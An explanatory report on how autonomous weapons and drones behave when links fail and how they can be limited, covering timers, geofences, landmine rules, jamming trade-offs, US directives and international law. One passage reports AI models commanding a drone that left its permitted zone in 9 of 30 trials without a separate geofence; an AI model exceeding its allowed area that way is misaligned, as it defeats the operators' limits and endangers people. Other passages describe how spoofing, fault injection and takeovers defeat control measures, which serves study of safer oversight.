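The owner of a remotely controlled machine can decide in advance what it will do if the link fails. The control station sends the machine regular messages. If none arrives for a set number of seconds, the machine's software classifies the link as lost and starts the preset action.

| Stored action | Advantage | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The owner recovers the machine and can examine it | The stored route or landing place may be wrong or out of date |
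| Loiter | The link has time to recover | The machine uses up fuel and may still be armed |
| Land | The flight ends quickly | The machine may come down among people or in enemy hands |
| Self-destruct | The enemy cannot capture the machine | Debris may hurt people below, and a brief radio fault may destroy a working machine |
| Continue | Jamming the link does not stop the attack | Nobody can cancel the attack |

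*Glitch in the Sky* (2026) describes how this works in PX4, another open-source autopilot. The software checks the radio link, satellite position and battery. If one of them fails, it can send the drone back to its launch site, land it, switch off its motors or end the flight. The paper warns that the check itself is vulnerable, because an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply at exactly the right moment could make the software ignore a serious fault.

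Drones often return home automatically. A drone testing manual, the *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025), describes return-to-home as a common precaution against power and communication problems. But the drone can only return to the place its software has stored as home, which may not be safe. In another case from *Mission (Im)possible*, an operator changes the home position during a flight and accidentally places it inside a no-fly zone. The mistake has no effect until the drone has to return, perhaps much later, and flies straight into the zone.

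For armed machines, Scharre distinguishes three sets of rules for a lost link:

- **Fail-safe.** The machine attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and may defend itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- **Fail-dangerous.** The machine may also use limited lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-deadly.** The machine may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

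The word "safe" is misleading here. Even under the strictest rules, the weapon in the earlier ceasefire example would destroy the ammunition depot, because its commander approved that target before the link failed. To prevent that, the approval would have to expire when the link failed.

### Limits on time, area and ammunition

**Time.** A countdown starts when the operator launches or arms the weapon. At zero, the weapon disarms, lands or destroys itself. This works without a radio link, but a short time limit can still leave a large area at risk. A drone flying at 50 metres per second with a ten-minute limit can travel

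50 × 600 = 30,000 metres, or 30 kilometres.

A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and has a ten-minute shutdown timer can travel 30 kilometres in still air before it shuts down. If it can turn in any direction, its possible targets lie within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg. A tailwind of ten metres per second would extend its range to 36 kilometres. Keeping it within five kilometres in still air would require a limit of 100 seconds, which may be too short for it to find a target. If the countdown starts only when the link fails, the circle is centred on the drone's position at that moment.

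Scharre's comparison of two anti-radar weapons shows how much time in the air matters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The other weapon, the Harpy, can search for more than 30 times as long. If both weapons had the same recognition fault, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across something it should not attack.

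Geofencing software compares the machine's position with a stored boundary and turns the machine back or disarms it. The software has to act early because a drone needs room to turn. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 50 metres per second that banks at 30 degrees travels about 440 metres further forward before it is flying parallel to the boundary.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports a small test of such boundaries, in which AI models commanded a drone on a mission that would take it outside its permitted zone. The drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials with control software that had no geofence, but never with the paper's own software. The results are weak evidence about combat, because the developers ran all the tests themselves and flew their real flights slowly inside a cage. They still suggest that a boundary in separate software is more dependable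 than an AI model's own judgement.

Geofences can also fail. *Mission (Im)possible* describes no-fly zones that the autopilot did not properly enforce, and a drone that became trapped between two of them. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* gives an example of a drone that suddenly began to behave on its second mission as it had on its first. Since a mission's instructions include its geofence, this kind of fault could restore an old boundary. Spoofing is a more basic problem, because a geofence based on satellite positions would not have stopped the spoofed drone in the earlier example. A countdown would still have worked if it did not take its time from the satellites.

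An army can also limit a robot's attacks by loading fewer rounds. If the robot in the formula's example carried only four, it could attack at most four times, however long its operator took to notice. This limit is the hardest for a software fault or a hacker to defeat. Scharre notes that a malfunctioning Harpy can hit only one wrong target because it destroys itself in the attack, while a drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out.

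A single warhead can kill many people, and many small machines can carry as much ammunition as one big one. Machines that cooperate pose another problem. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a swarm that divides up a search area. When one drone drops out, the software gives its share to the others. In an armed swarm with the same design, shutting down one drone might pass its targets to another, so a stop command would also have to cancel the task.

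### Self-deactivation and the landmine rules

Landmines are the best precedent for weapons that must become harmless on their own, because nobody can call them back and they may outlast a war by decades. The treaty *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) defines three ways to do this. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up. A self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable. A self-deactivating mine stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

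The treaty's technical annex requires two fail-safe mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by artillery, rocket or aircraft. The mines must be designed so that at least 90 percent of those activated destroy themselves within 30 days. They must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

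| For 10,000 activated mines | Most that the design standard allows |
|---|---|
| Have not destroyed themselves after 30 days | 1,000 |
| Still work as mines after 120 days | 10 |

If the first mechanism fails to disable 1,000 mines, the back-up has to disable at least 99 percent of them to leave no more than ten. Neither mechanism needs to be nearly perfect. If they fail independently, failure rates of 10 percent for the first and 1 percent for the back-up are enough, because together they leave only 0.1 percent of the mines active (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001).

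The two failures may not be independent, since cold or a manufacturing fault could cause both. A battery is a good back-up if the mine needs power to explode, because the mine becomes harmless when the battery runs flat.

The figures are design limits and do not guarantee what will happen in a particular minefield. Some of the 1,000 mines left after 30 days may already have stopped working for another reason. After 120 days, up to 990 that no longer work as mines may still be on the ground with explosive inside. Somebody still has to clear them, and a person who finds one cannot tell it from the ten that work.

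A flat battery would bring down a small electric drone, but it would not necessarily make the warhead safe. The Ukrainian drone that came down in Finland in March 2026 still had its warhead. For self-deactivation to work, the fuse has to depend on the drone's battery or have its own timer.

### When "off" is dangerous

The ICRC warns that stopping a machine immediately can be more dangerous than waiting. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a self-driving car that brakes suddenly on a busy road may cause a crash. The American standard for industrial robots addresses this danger by requiring that a robot arm not drop its load on the workers below when the power fails. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down, but its core still produced heat and, without cooling water, kept getting hotter.

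Designers can avoid some of these problems by giving a weapon separate controls for attacking and moving. One command would lock a drone's weapons while its engine and navigation kept running, and another would bring it down. An operator could safely use the first on mere suspicion, because a false alarm would only cause a delay. If the only control makes a two-tonne aircraft crash, an operator will want to be nearly certain before using it.

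A ship's last defence is a harder case because attacking is its whole purpose. If a Phalanx gun starts to track a friendly helicopter, switching the gun off protects the helicopter, but it may also let a missile sink the ship if one is ten seconds away. No setting is safe in both situations, and the crew may not know which one they are in. The least harmful state therefore depends on the circumstances as well as on the machine.

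Extra safeguards can also introduce faults, since UNIDIR notes that every added feature is another part that can fail or interact with the others unexpectedly. People may also take more risks when they think something else will catch their mistakes. The standby precaution before the F/A-18 shootdown shows how an added safeguard can contribute to an accident. These risks are a reason to prefer a few simple limits, such as a timer and a small magazine, to a long chain of software checks.

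### The jamming trade-off

If a weapon stops when it loses contact, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can stop it by breaking the link. A weapon that keeps operating without contact is much harder to jam, but its owner cannot call it back. The submersibles in Leys's scenario are an extreme example of this second type.

In a hypothetical example, an army flies 50 missions with 100 drones each, and jamming cuts the links of 40 drones on every mission. Commanders want to cancel one mission's attack after launch. If the drones stop when they lose contact, the army loses 40 wanted attacks on each of the other 49 missions, or 1,960 in total. If they continue, they carry out 40 unwanted attacks. Continuing is therefore better unless an unwanted attack does more than 49 times as much harm as a wanted one does good.

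During ceasefire talks, the commanders might expect to cancel half of the missions. Stopping drones that lose their link would then prevent as many unwanted attacks as wanted ones, so stopping is better if an unwanted attack does even slightly more harm than a wanted one does good. An army could therefore reasonably let its drones continue in the middle of a war and set them to stop when peace is close. It would have to change the setting before launch, since it cannot reach a drone that has already lost its link.

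The example leaves out the enemy's response. Once the enemy learns that the drones stop when they lose contact, it has more reason to build jammers, and 40 lost links may become 90. UNIDIR points out that, for this reason, commanders may not want their weapons to be too predictable. They may also choose radio silence to keep an attack secret, even though they then cannot monitor or stop the weapon themselves.

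The army could compromise by letting a drone that loses contact attack fixed military targets that a person has approved, but not look for new ones. It could also have an operator renew the drone's permission every few minutes, so that jamming would end the mission only if it was prolonged. Scharre suggests placing operators in crewed vehicles nearby, where they could approve attacks over a short-range link that is harder to jam. That would put the operators closer to the enemy, which uncrewed machines were partly meant to avoid.

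Cutting a machine's link to its owner, which some people might want to do to keep hackers out, makes a takeover somewhat less likely but potentially much worse. Scharre calls this a strange choice. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and the owner would then have no way to regain control.

### Scharre's argument and the military reply

Scharre starts from normal accidents theory, which holds that failures in complex systems are inevitable. If so, an army has to limit the damage from failures as well as try to prevent them. Scharre thinks a person who approves each attack limits the damage like a circuit breaker, because one bad decision does not lead automatically to the next.

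People make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misidentify the same vehicle in the same way on the same day, but thousands of copies of one program might. Scharre's greatest fear is mass fratricide, in which a whole fleet of autonomous weapons attacks its own side.

Patriot is Scharre's main example. People were involved in both fatal shootdowns in 2003 and failed to prevent them, but they then stopped the system. Scharre argues that the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was too rare to recur, while a Patriot that nobody could switch off might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. This is plausible, though Scharre is comparing Patriot with a system that never existed.

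Scharre also warns that a low accident rate can sound safer than it is. A weapon that wrongly attacks its own side in one of every 10,000 encounters might seem reliable. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot could have millions of encounters with friendly forces in a campaign. Two million encounters at that rate would produce 200 mistaken attacks. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, so its actual rate was probably closer to one in a million, which was still high enough that commanders restricted it.

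The military case for autonomy rests partly on the same facts about radio. Defense One (2015) notes that autonomous weapons could be useful where enemies jam communications or signals travel badly, as they do underwater. Speed is another reason. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire without waiting for approval, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a human crew. A third reason is that American forces may face enemies willing to use fully autonomous weapons, as NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, warns.

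The argument from speed is convincing for defence against missiles, and Scharre accepts it. It is much weaker for weapons that hunt people, because attackers on foot move so slowly that a defender loses little by waiting for a person's approval. The argument about opponents justifies building weapons that can survive jamming, but not leaving out timers or magazine limits. An army that gives up those limits endangers its own soldiers first. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* similarly argues that the risk of very fast friendly-fire accidents gives armies their own incentive to keep people involved.

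In some weapons, software and a person can both guard against mistaken fire. Scharre's preferred example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over military bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire around them. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button to approve the shot. Each safeguard can catch some of the other's mistakes, but the human check adds no protection if the operator approves every target.

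Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers cases where live supervision is impractical because events are too fast for people to follow or so slow that nobody can stay alert, such as a submersible's long voyage through empty ocean. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state their medical wishes in case they later cannot decide. Commanders would study the weapon in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and set out beforehand what it may do. This would give them time to think about limits. The directive would not stop a weapon that had departed from its instructions, so the weapon would still need a timer or some other physical limit.

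### Showing others that control is lost

An owner that cannot stop a weapon may still be able to tell other people that nobody is commanding it. They could then take cover, shoot the weapon down and perhaps avoid blaming the owner for ordering the attack. The signal could come from the machine itself, a public warning or a call between governments.

**Beacons.** A machine that loses its link could broadcast its identity, its position and a standard message that it has no operator. This would work because the machine can detect radio silence, but it would not help with most other failures. After a target-recognition error, the software still classifies the target as correct, so nothing would trigger the beacon. A spoofed drone would broadcast the wrong position, and an outsider who had taken over the machine could switch the beacon off.

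A beacon would also help an enemy by showing air defences where to aim and revealing that jamming had worked. In wartime, few commanders would accept that risk for a drone on its way to a target, though they might for one that had already disarmed itself and was flying home.

A government could easily fake the signal by ordering an attack and switching on the beacon to make it look like an accident. Authentication could prove that the signal came from the owner's machine, but not that it was true. The signal would be more believable if the same circuit that switched on the beacon also disarmed the warhead, since a later explosion would show that the signal was false. Foreign governments would still need some way to verify the design.

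An owner can warn people away from the area. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces already declare exclusion zones around some weapons for civilian ships and aircraft, and use fences, signs and voice warnings on land. These measures work only if people receive the warning and can leave. Boulanin and colleagues judge that warnings and fences ultimately failed to protect civilians from landmines.

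The landmine treaty shows how governments have balanced warnings against secrecy. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* prescribes red or orange signs with the word "mines" in the local language. It requires advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. It also recognizes the "phoney minefield", an area without mines that imitates a real one. While an army is on enemy territory, either side may withhold the locations of mines for security reasons. Governments would probably want similar exceptions for drones, since a false warning about a runaway weapon could clear shipping from a strait or ground enemy aircraft.

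A hotline lets officials ask questions and exchange details that would be dangerous to broadcast. But a call is too slow if the weapon is two minutes from its target, and the owner can't call until it knows about the failure. A caller can also lie as easily as a beacon's owner can.

The caller can make the claim more credible by including facts that the other side can check. For example, the owner of a stray drone could say that it will fly north-west at 50 metres per second, turn at a certain lake and run out of fuel by 19:40. If radar shows the drone doing this, the claim becomes more believable, though a planned attack could follow the same route until its last few minutes. The owner would also reveal the drone's speed, route and range. A government may be willing to share those facts about one old drone in peacetime, but much less willing during a war in which it has hundreds of the same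 type in the air.

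## What military rules and international law require

Few rules require an army to fit its weapons with timers, cut-off switches or beacons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 probably contains the most detailed public rules on controlling such weapons. These rules are departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change them without Congress, and they don't bind any other country.

The Department of Defense applies the directive to armed machines with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It would not cover the US Army surveillance drone that flew 630 miles after losing its link.

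### The directive's clauses on control

An American weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2012 version of this rule mentioned only time. A weapon that cannot keep within these limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has also lost its link to the operator, it cannot get that input and must stop.

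Leys's submersibles had no time limit, and this clause would have required the US Navy to decide how long their hunt should last. But the directive sets no maximum, and an admiral might intend the hunt to last as long as the war. No one could then tell a submersible without a communications link that the war had ended.

The clause would not have protected the ammunition depot in the ceasefire example, because the weapon hit where and when its commander had chosen. The directive doesn't specify whether intentions at launch or at impact count. Spoofing could also defeat the area limit, as it can defeat a geofence.

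The 2012 directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that the weapons would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 text has no such rule and mentions poor communications only in its list of the causes of failure.

The omission probably matters less than it appears to. A drone designed to start selecting and attacking targets on its own after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous, and would normally need approval from senior officials. Still, the old sentence gave engineers and investigators a specific requirement to check a weapon against. Neither version would have prevented the 2017 Reaper crash, since the aircraft selected no targets.

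The directive also requires "transparent feedback on system status". A weapon's controls must show clearly which actions its operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The F/A-18 shootdown might not have happened if a display at battalion headquarters had warned the tactical director that the Patriot launchers would fire as soon as they were ready. But the directive covers the controls that operators use, and it does not specify whether a supervisor at headquarters counts as an operator.

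Better status feedback would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew needed to know why the software had chosen the missile symbol. Another clause comes closer to meeting that need by calling for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. In the Reaper case, an engineer could reasonably read "transparent feedback" as covering only what the ground station had sent, or as also covering what the aircraft had received.

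The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. It does not require a physical cut-off or set a time limit for stopping the weapon. Even a perfect procedure would have been too slow at Lohatla. The soldiers in the ditch could not use the procedure themselves because it is for the robot's trained operators, whom they would have to reach first.

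The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require engineers to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". That would cover a system whose classifier keeps targeting ambulances, but only after a person or a monitoring program has recognized the attacks as mistakes.

### Which weapons need approval

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check, among other things, that the design can keep the weapon within its limits of time and area. The directive exempts from these approvals supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. Patriot, the system behind two of the best-documented mistakes, would probably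 be exempt if it were new today, but it would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for testing, training and displays.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define urgency.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. On control, the directive is weak because almost every requirement depends on an unmeasured word such as "appropriate", "clear" or "acceptable". Some vagueness is sensible, because ten seconds of unsupervised operation is far too long for a ship's gun among friendly helicopters but trivial for a submersible in mid-ocean. But the directive could have required each weapon's developers to publish a figure, at least inside the Pentagon.

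Allied standards are no more exact. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days from 5 June, to update the directive. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

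The Pentagon may have issued the revision by the deadline without announcing it, but no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the revision changes, or whether it restores a rule for lost links.

The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". By that definition, a drone that has lost its communications link is uncontrollable until the link is restored, even if it follows its programme exactly. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot be part of it.

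Other parts of the memorandum direct agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to adapt commercial AI. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out a secret shutdown switch controlled by a supplier. Such a switch could stop a faulty weapon, but it would also give someone outside the chain of command power over it.

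Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to warn about a hurried revision (Gallego, 2026). His letter points out that an enemy might take over or spoof an American weapon to kill civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel American forces or close its airspace to them. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this and whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were on their territory. Allies that knew would have someone to contact if a weapon behaved erratically.

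### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which the full Senate and the House would still have to pass. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and require:

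- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Target records and a collection of near misses would be especially useful for working out who was in control. Investigators could use target records to tell whether a weapon had misclassified a school bus or attacked it because somebody had selected it. Those records would have to survive the explosion, so the weapon might need to transmit them during its flight, which is difficult under jamming. A collection of near misses would help observers estimate how often malfunctions, lost links and takeovers occur, which they currently have little idea of. Officials with access, at least, could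 then replace the invented probabilities in the earlier Bayesian example with real ones.

The requirement for manual control would not help with a distant drone that has lost its link, so the fail-safe would have to work without an operator.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to establish that they work as expected in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The requirement for rigorous testing may achieve little if the office has too few staff to carry it out.

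### Who would hold authority

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy equipment and develop forces that normally belong to the army, navy and air force. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would set up its own component.

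A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

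None of these plans specifies who would authorize an attack. Under current American law, orders to combat forces go from the president to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commanders, most of whom oversee a region of the world. The directive makes those commanders responsible for using autonomous weapons as their designers and reviewers intended. The new command might only prepare drones and crews for these commanders, or it might run some attacks itself.

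The choice would matter to the patrol in the ditch. Suppose the new command set the robot's firing limits and a regional commander sent it to the wood. If the robot shot at the patrol because of a setting the new command had approved months earlier, the regional headquarters could truthfully report that it had ordered no attack. Someone would need both the authority to stop the robot and enough knowledge of its settings to recognize when to do so.

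### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has wanted binding international rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It proposes to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks for other autonomous weapons, and keep them away from places where civilians are present. It also wants effective human supervision, with "timely intervention and deactivation".

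These proposals are stricter than the American directive. If the robot in the wood had chosen the soldiers as targets by itself, the ban on targeting people would prohibit it, whether or not it worked properly. The ICRC would also restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships or radars. A petrol station is not military by nature, so the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would have broken this limit even if its software had worked properly. Leys's submersibles would meet the limit on targets but not those on duration and deactivation.

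Armies have a serious objection to the supervision requirement because of the jamming trade-off. The ICRC would have to reply that jamming is a foreseeable condition of war, and that an army that cannot supervise a weapon through it should set tighter limits in advance or choose another weapon. That seems reasonable for a drone over a city, but it is harder to accept for a navy that wants to attack warships in empty water.

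### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that also limits landmines. A group of government experts works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles, including that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. In 2023 it agreed that states should, when necessary, limit what these weapons target and how long, where and at what scale they operate.

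The group then received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The Cove notes that 42 states said in a joint statement to the group in September 2025 that they considered its draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organizations want regulation or a ban.

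Outside the group, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called on governments in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. In December 2024, a General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations received 166 votes in favour and three against, including Russia's. Such resolutions aren't binding, and a single country can still block consensus in Geneva.

No new treaty rule can be in force by the end of 2026, whatever the review conference decided. A protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound by it, and then only for states that accept it. Existing law still requires armies to distinguish between military and civilian targets, take feasible precautions and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The people who plan and launch an attack have these duties even when they use an autonomous weapon.

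### When a state must answer for its weapons

Suppose that Country A, at war with Country B, sends out submarine drones to sink B's warships. The drones' software misclassifies two warships from neutral Country C, and the drones sink both. Nobody in Country A intended or ordered an attack on those ships.

International lawyers usually start with the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001). Courts often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

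The first condition is easy to meet here because Country A's navy is part of the state and its officers launched the drones. A state is also responsible for what its soldiers do in an official capacity, even if they exceed or disobey their orders. It would be odd if Country A were responsible for a disobedient captain but not for a faulty drone.

Whether Country A broke an obligation is more difficult. The articles contain no general requirement of intent or carelessness, so whether either matters depends on the particular rule. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. On a strict reading, Country A broke that rule when its weapons sank Country C's ships, and its mistake is no defence. The strongest reason for this reading is that Country A chose to release a weapon that selects its own targets. If unintended attacks were exempt, a state could reduce its liability by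 using less predictable weapons, and the victims would bear the losses.

Some lawyers think a use of force is illegal only if the state intended to use it against the victim. The International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms gives them some support. The court had to decide whether Iran had first carried out an armed attack on the United States. It considered whether a missile and mines that damaged ships had been meant for American vessels, and found no proof that they had. However, the court was discussing the right of self-defence, and a state can owe compensation for an act that doesn't give the victim a right to respond with force.

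Much of the difficulty goes away if Country A's responsibility is treated separately from Country C's right to use force. If Country A is responsible, it must stop the attacks and make reparation for the damage. Country C may use force in self-defence only if that is necessary, and bombing Country A's ports would hardly be necessary after a mistake that is already over. Destroying the remaining drones might well be lawful, since they could sink a third ship.

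A commander who takes every feasible precaution and still makes an honest, reasonable mistake may not have broken the law of war. But a drone has no beliefs that could be honest or reasonable, so a court would have to examine what Country A's officers knew at launch. Their precautions should have included testing the software on neutral ships. The second sinking is harder to excuse than the first if the navy had learned of the error in between and could have recalled the drones.

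A state can also plead force majeure, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control that makes it materially impossible to comply. The commission's examples include bad weather that diverts an aircraft into another country. Ukraine could make a similar argument about drones that Russian jamming pushed into the Baltic states. However, a state cannot use this defence if it caused the situation or accepted the risk. After dozens of stray flights, jamming near Russian ports was foreseeable, so routing drones close to the border would weaken Ukraine's case.

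If an outsider has taken over the weapon, the attack is the outsider's act, and if the outsider was working for another state, that state is responsible. The owner might still be at fault for poor security, but that is a separate and usually less serious failing. Establishing who is responsible then depends on the evidence of control described earlier, most of which the owner will usually hold.

Governments often settle such disputes without deciding who was legally right. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Country A could compensate Country C's sailors in the same way.

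### Whether anyone is guilty of a crime

A state can owe compensation even if nobody goes to prison. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. For example, an officer who believed the drones would attack only Country B's ships did not intend to sink Country C's.

The difficult case is an officer who knew that the weapon might well attack the wrong target. Suppose tests had shown that its software correctly identified fewer than half of vehicles in poor video, and the officer launched it into a busy town anyway. Some international courts have treated this kind of recklessness as enough for certain war crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute is generally stricter and requires that the accused knew the harm would follow in the ordinary course of events, so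 knowing that the risk was large may not be enough.

The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't easily apply to attacks by faulty robots. Under it, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. A robot isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, so when it malfunctions, there is no crime for its commander to prevent.

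National military law can reach further, because it often punishes negligence. India dismissed three officers over the missile that landed in Pakistan, though it did not accuse them of intending an attack. But when software is involved, the fault may be divided among several people. A programmer leaves out an unusual case, a tester runs out of time, and a commander relies on a certificate that both of them helped to produce. Each may have done an acceptable job by ordinary standards. Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that the same is true of many accidents with complicated machines, and that a state can still pay compensation. That answer will not satisfy victims who want a person to face trial.

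People operated the weapons in the two recent airliner shootdowns that led to convictions. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this didn't excuse the defendants, because they had no legal right to take part in the fighting. A soldier in a regular army who made the same mistake would have had a much better defence.

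In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. It gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile system, who the court said had fired without permission. Relatives of the dead rejected the trial and wanted more senior officials to answer for the attack. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice, where a commander's disobedience would not by itself excuse the state.
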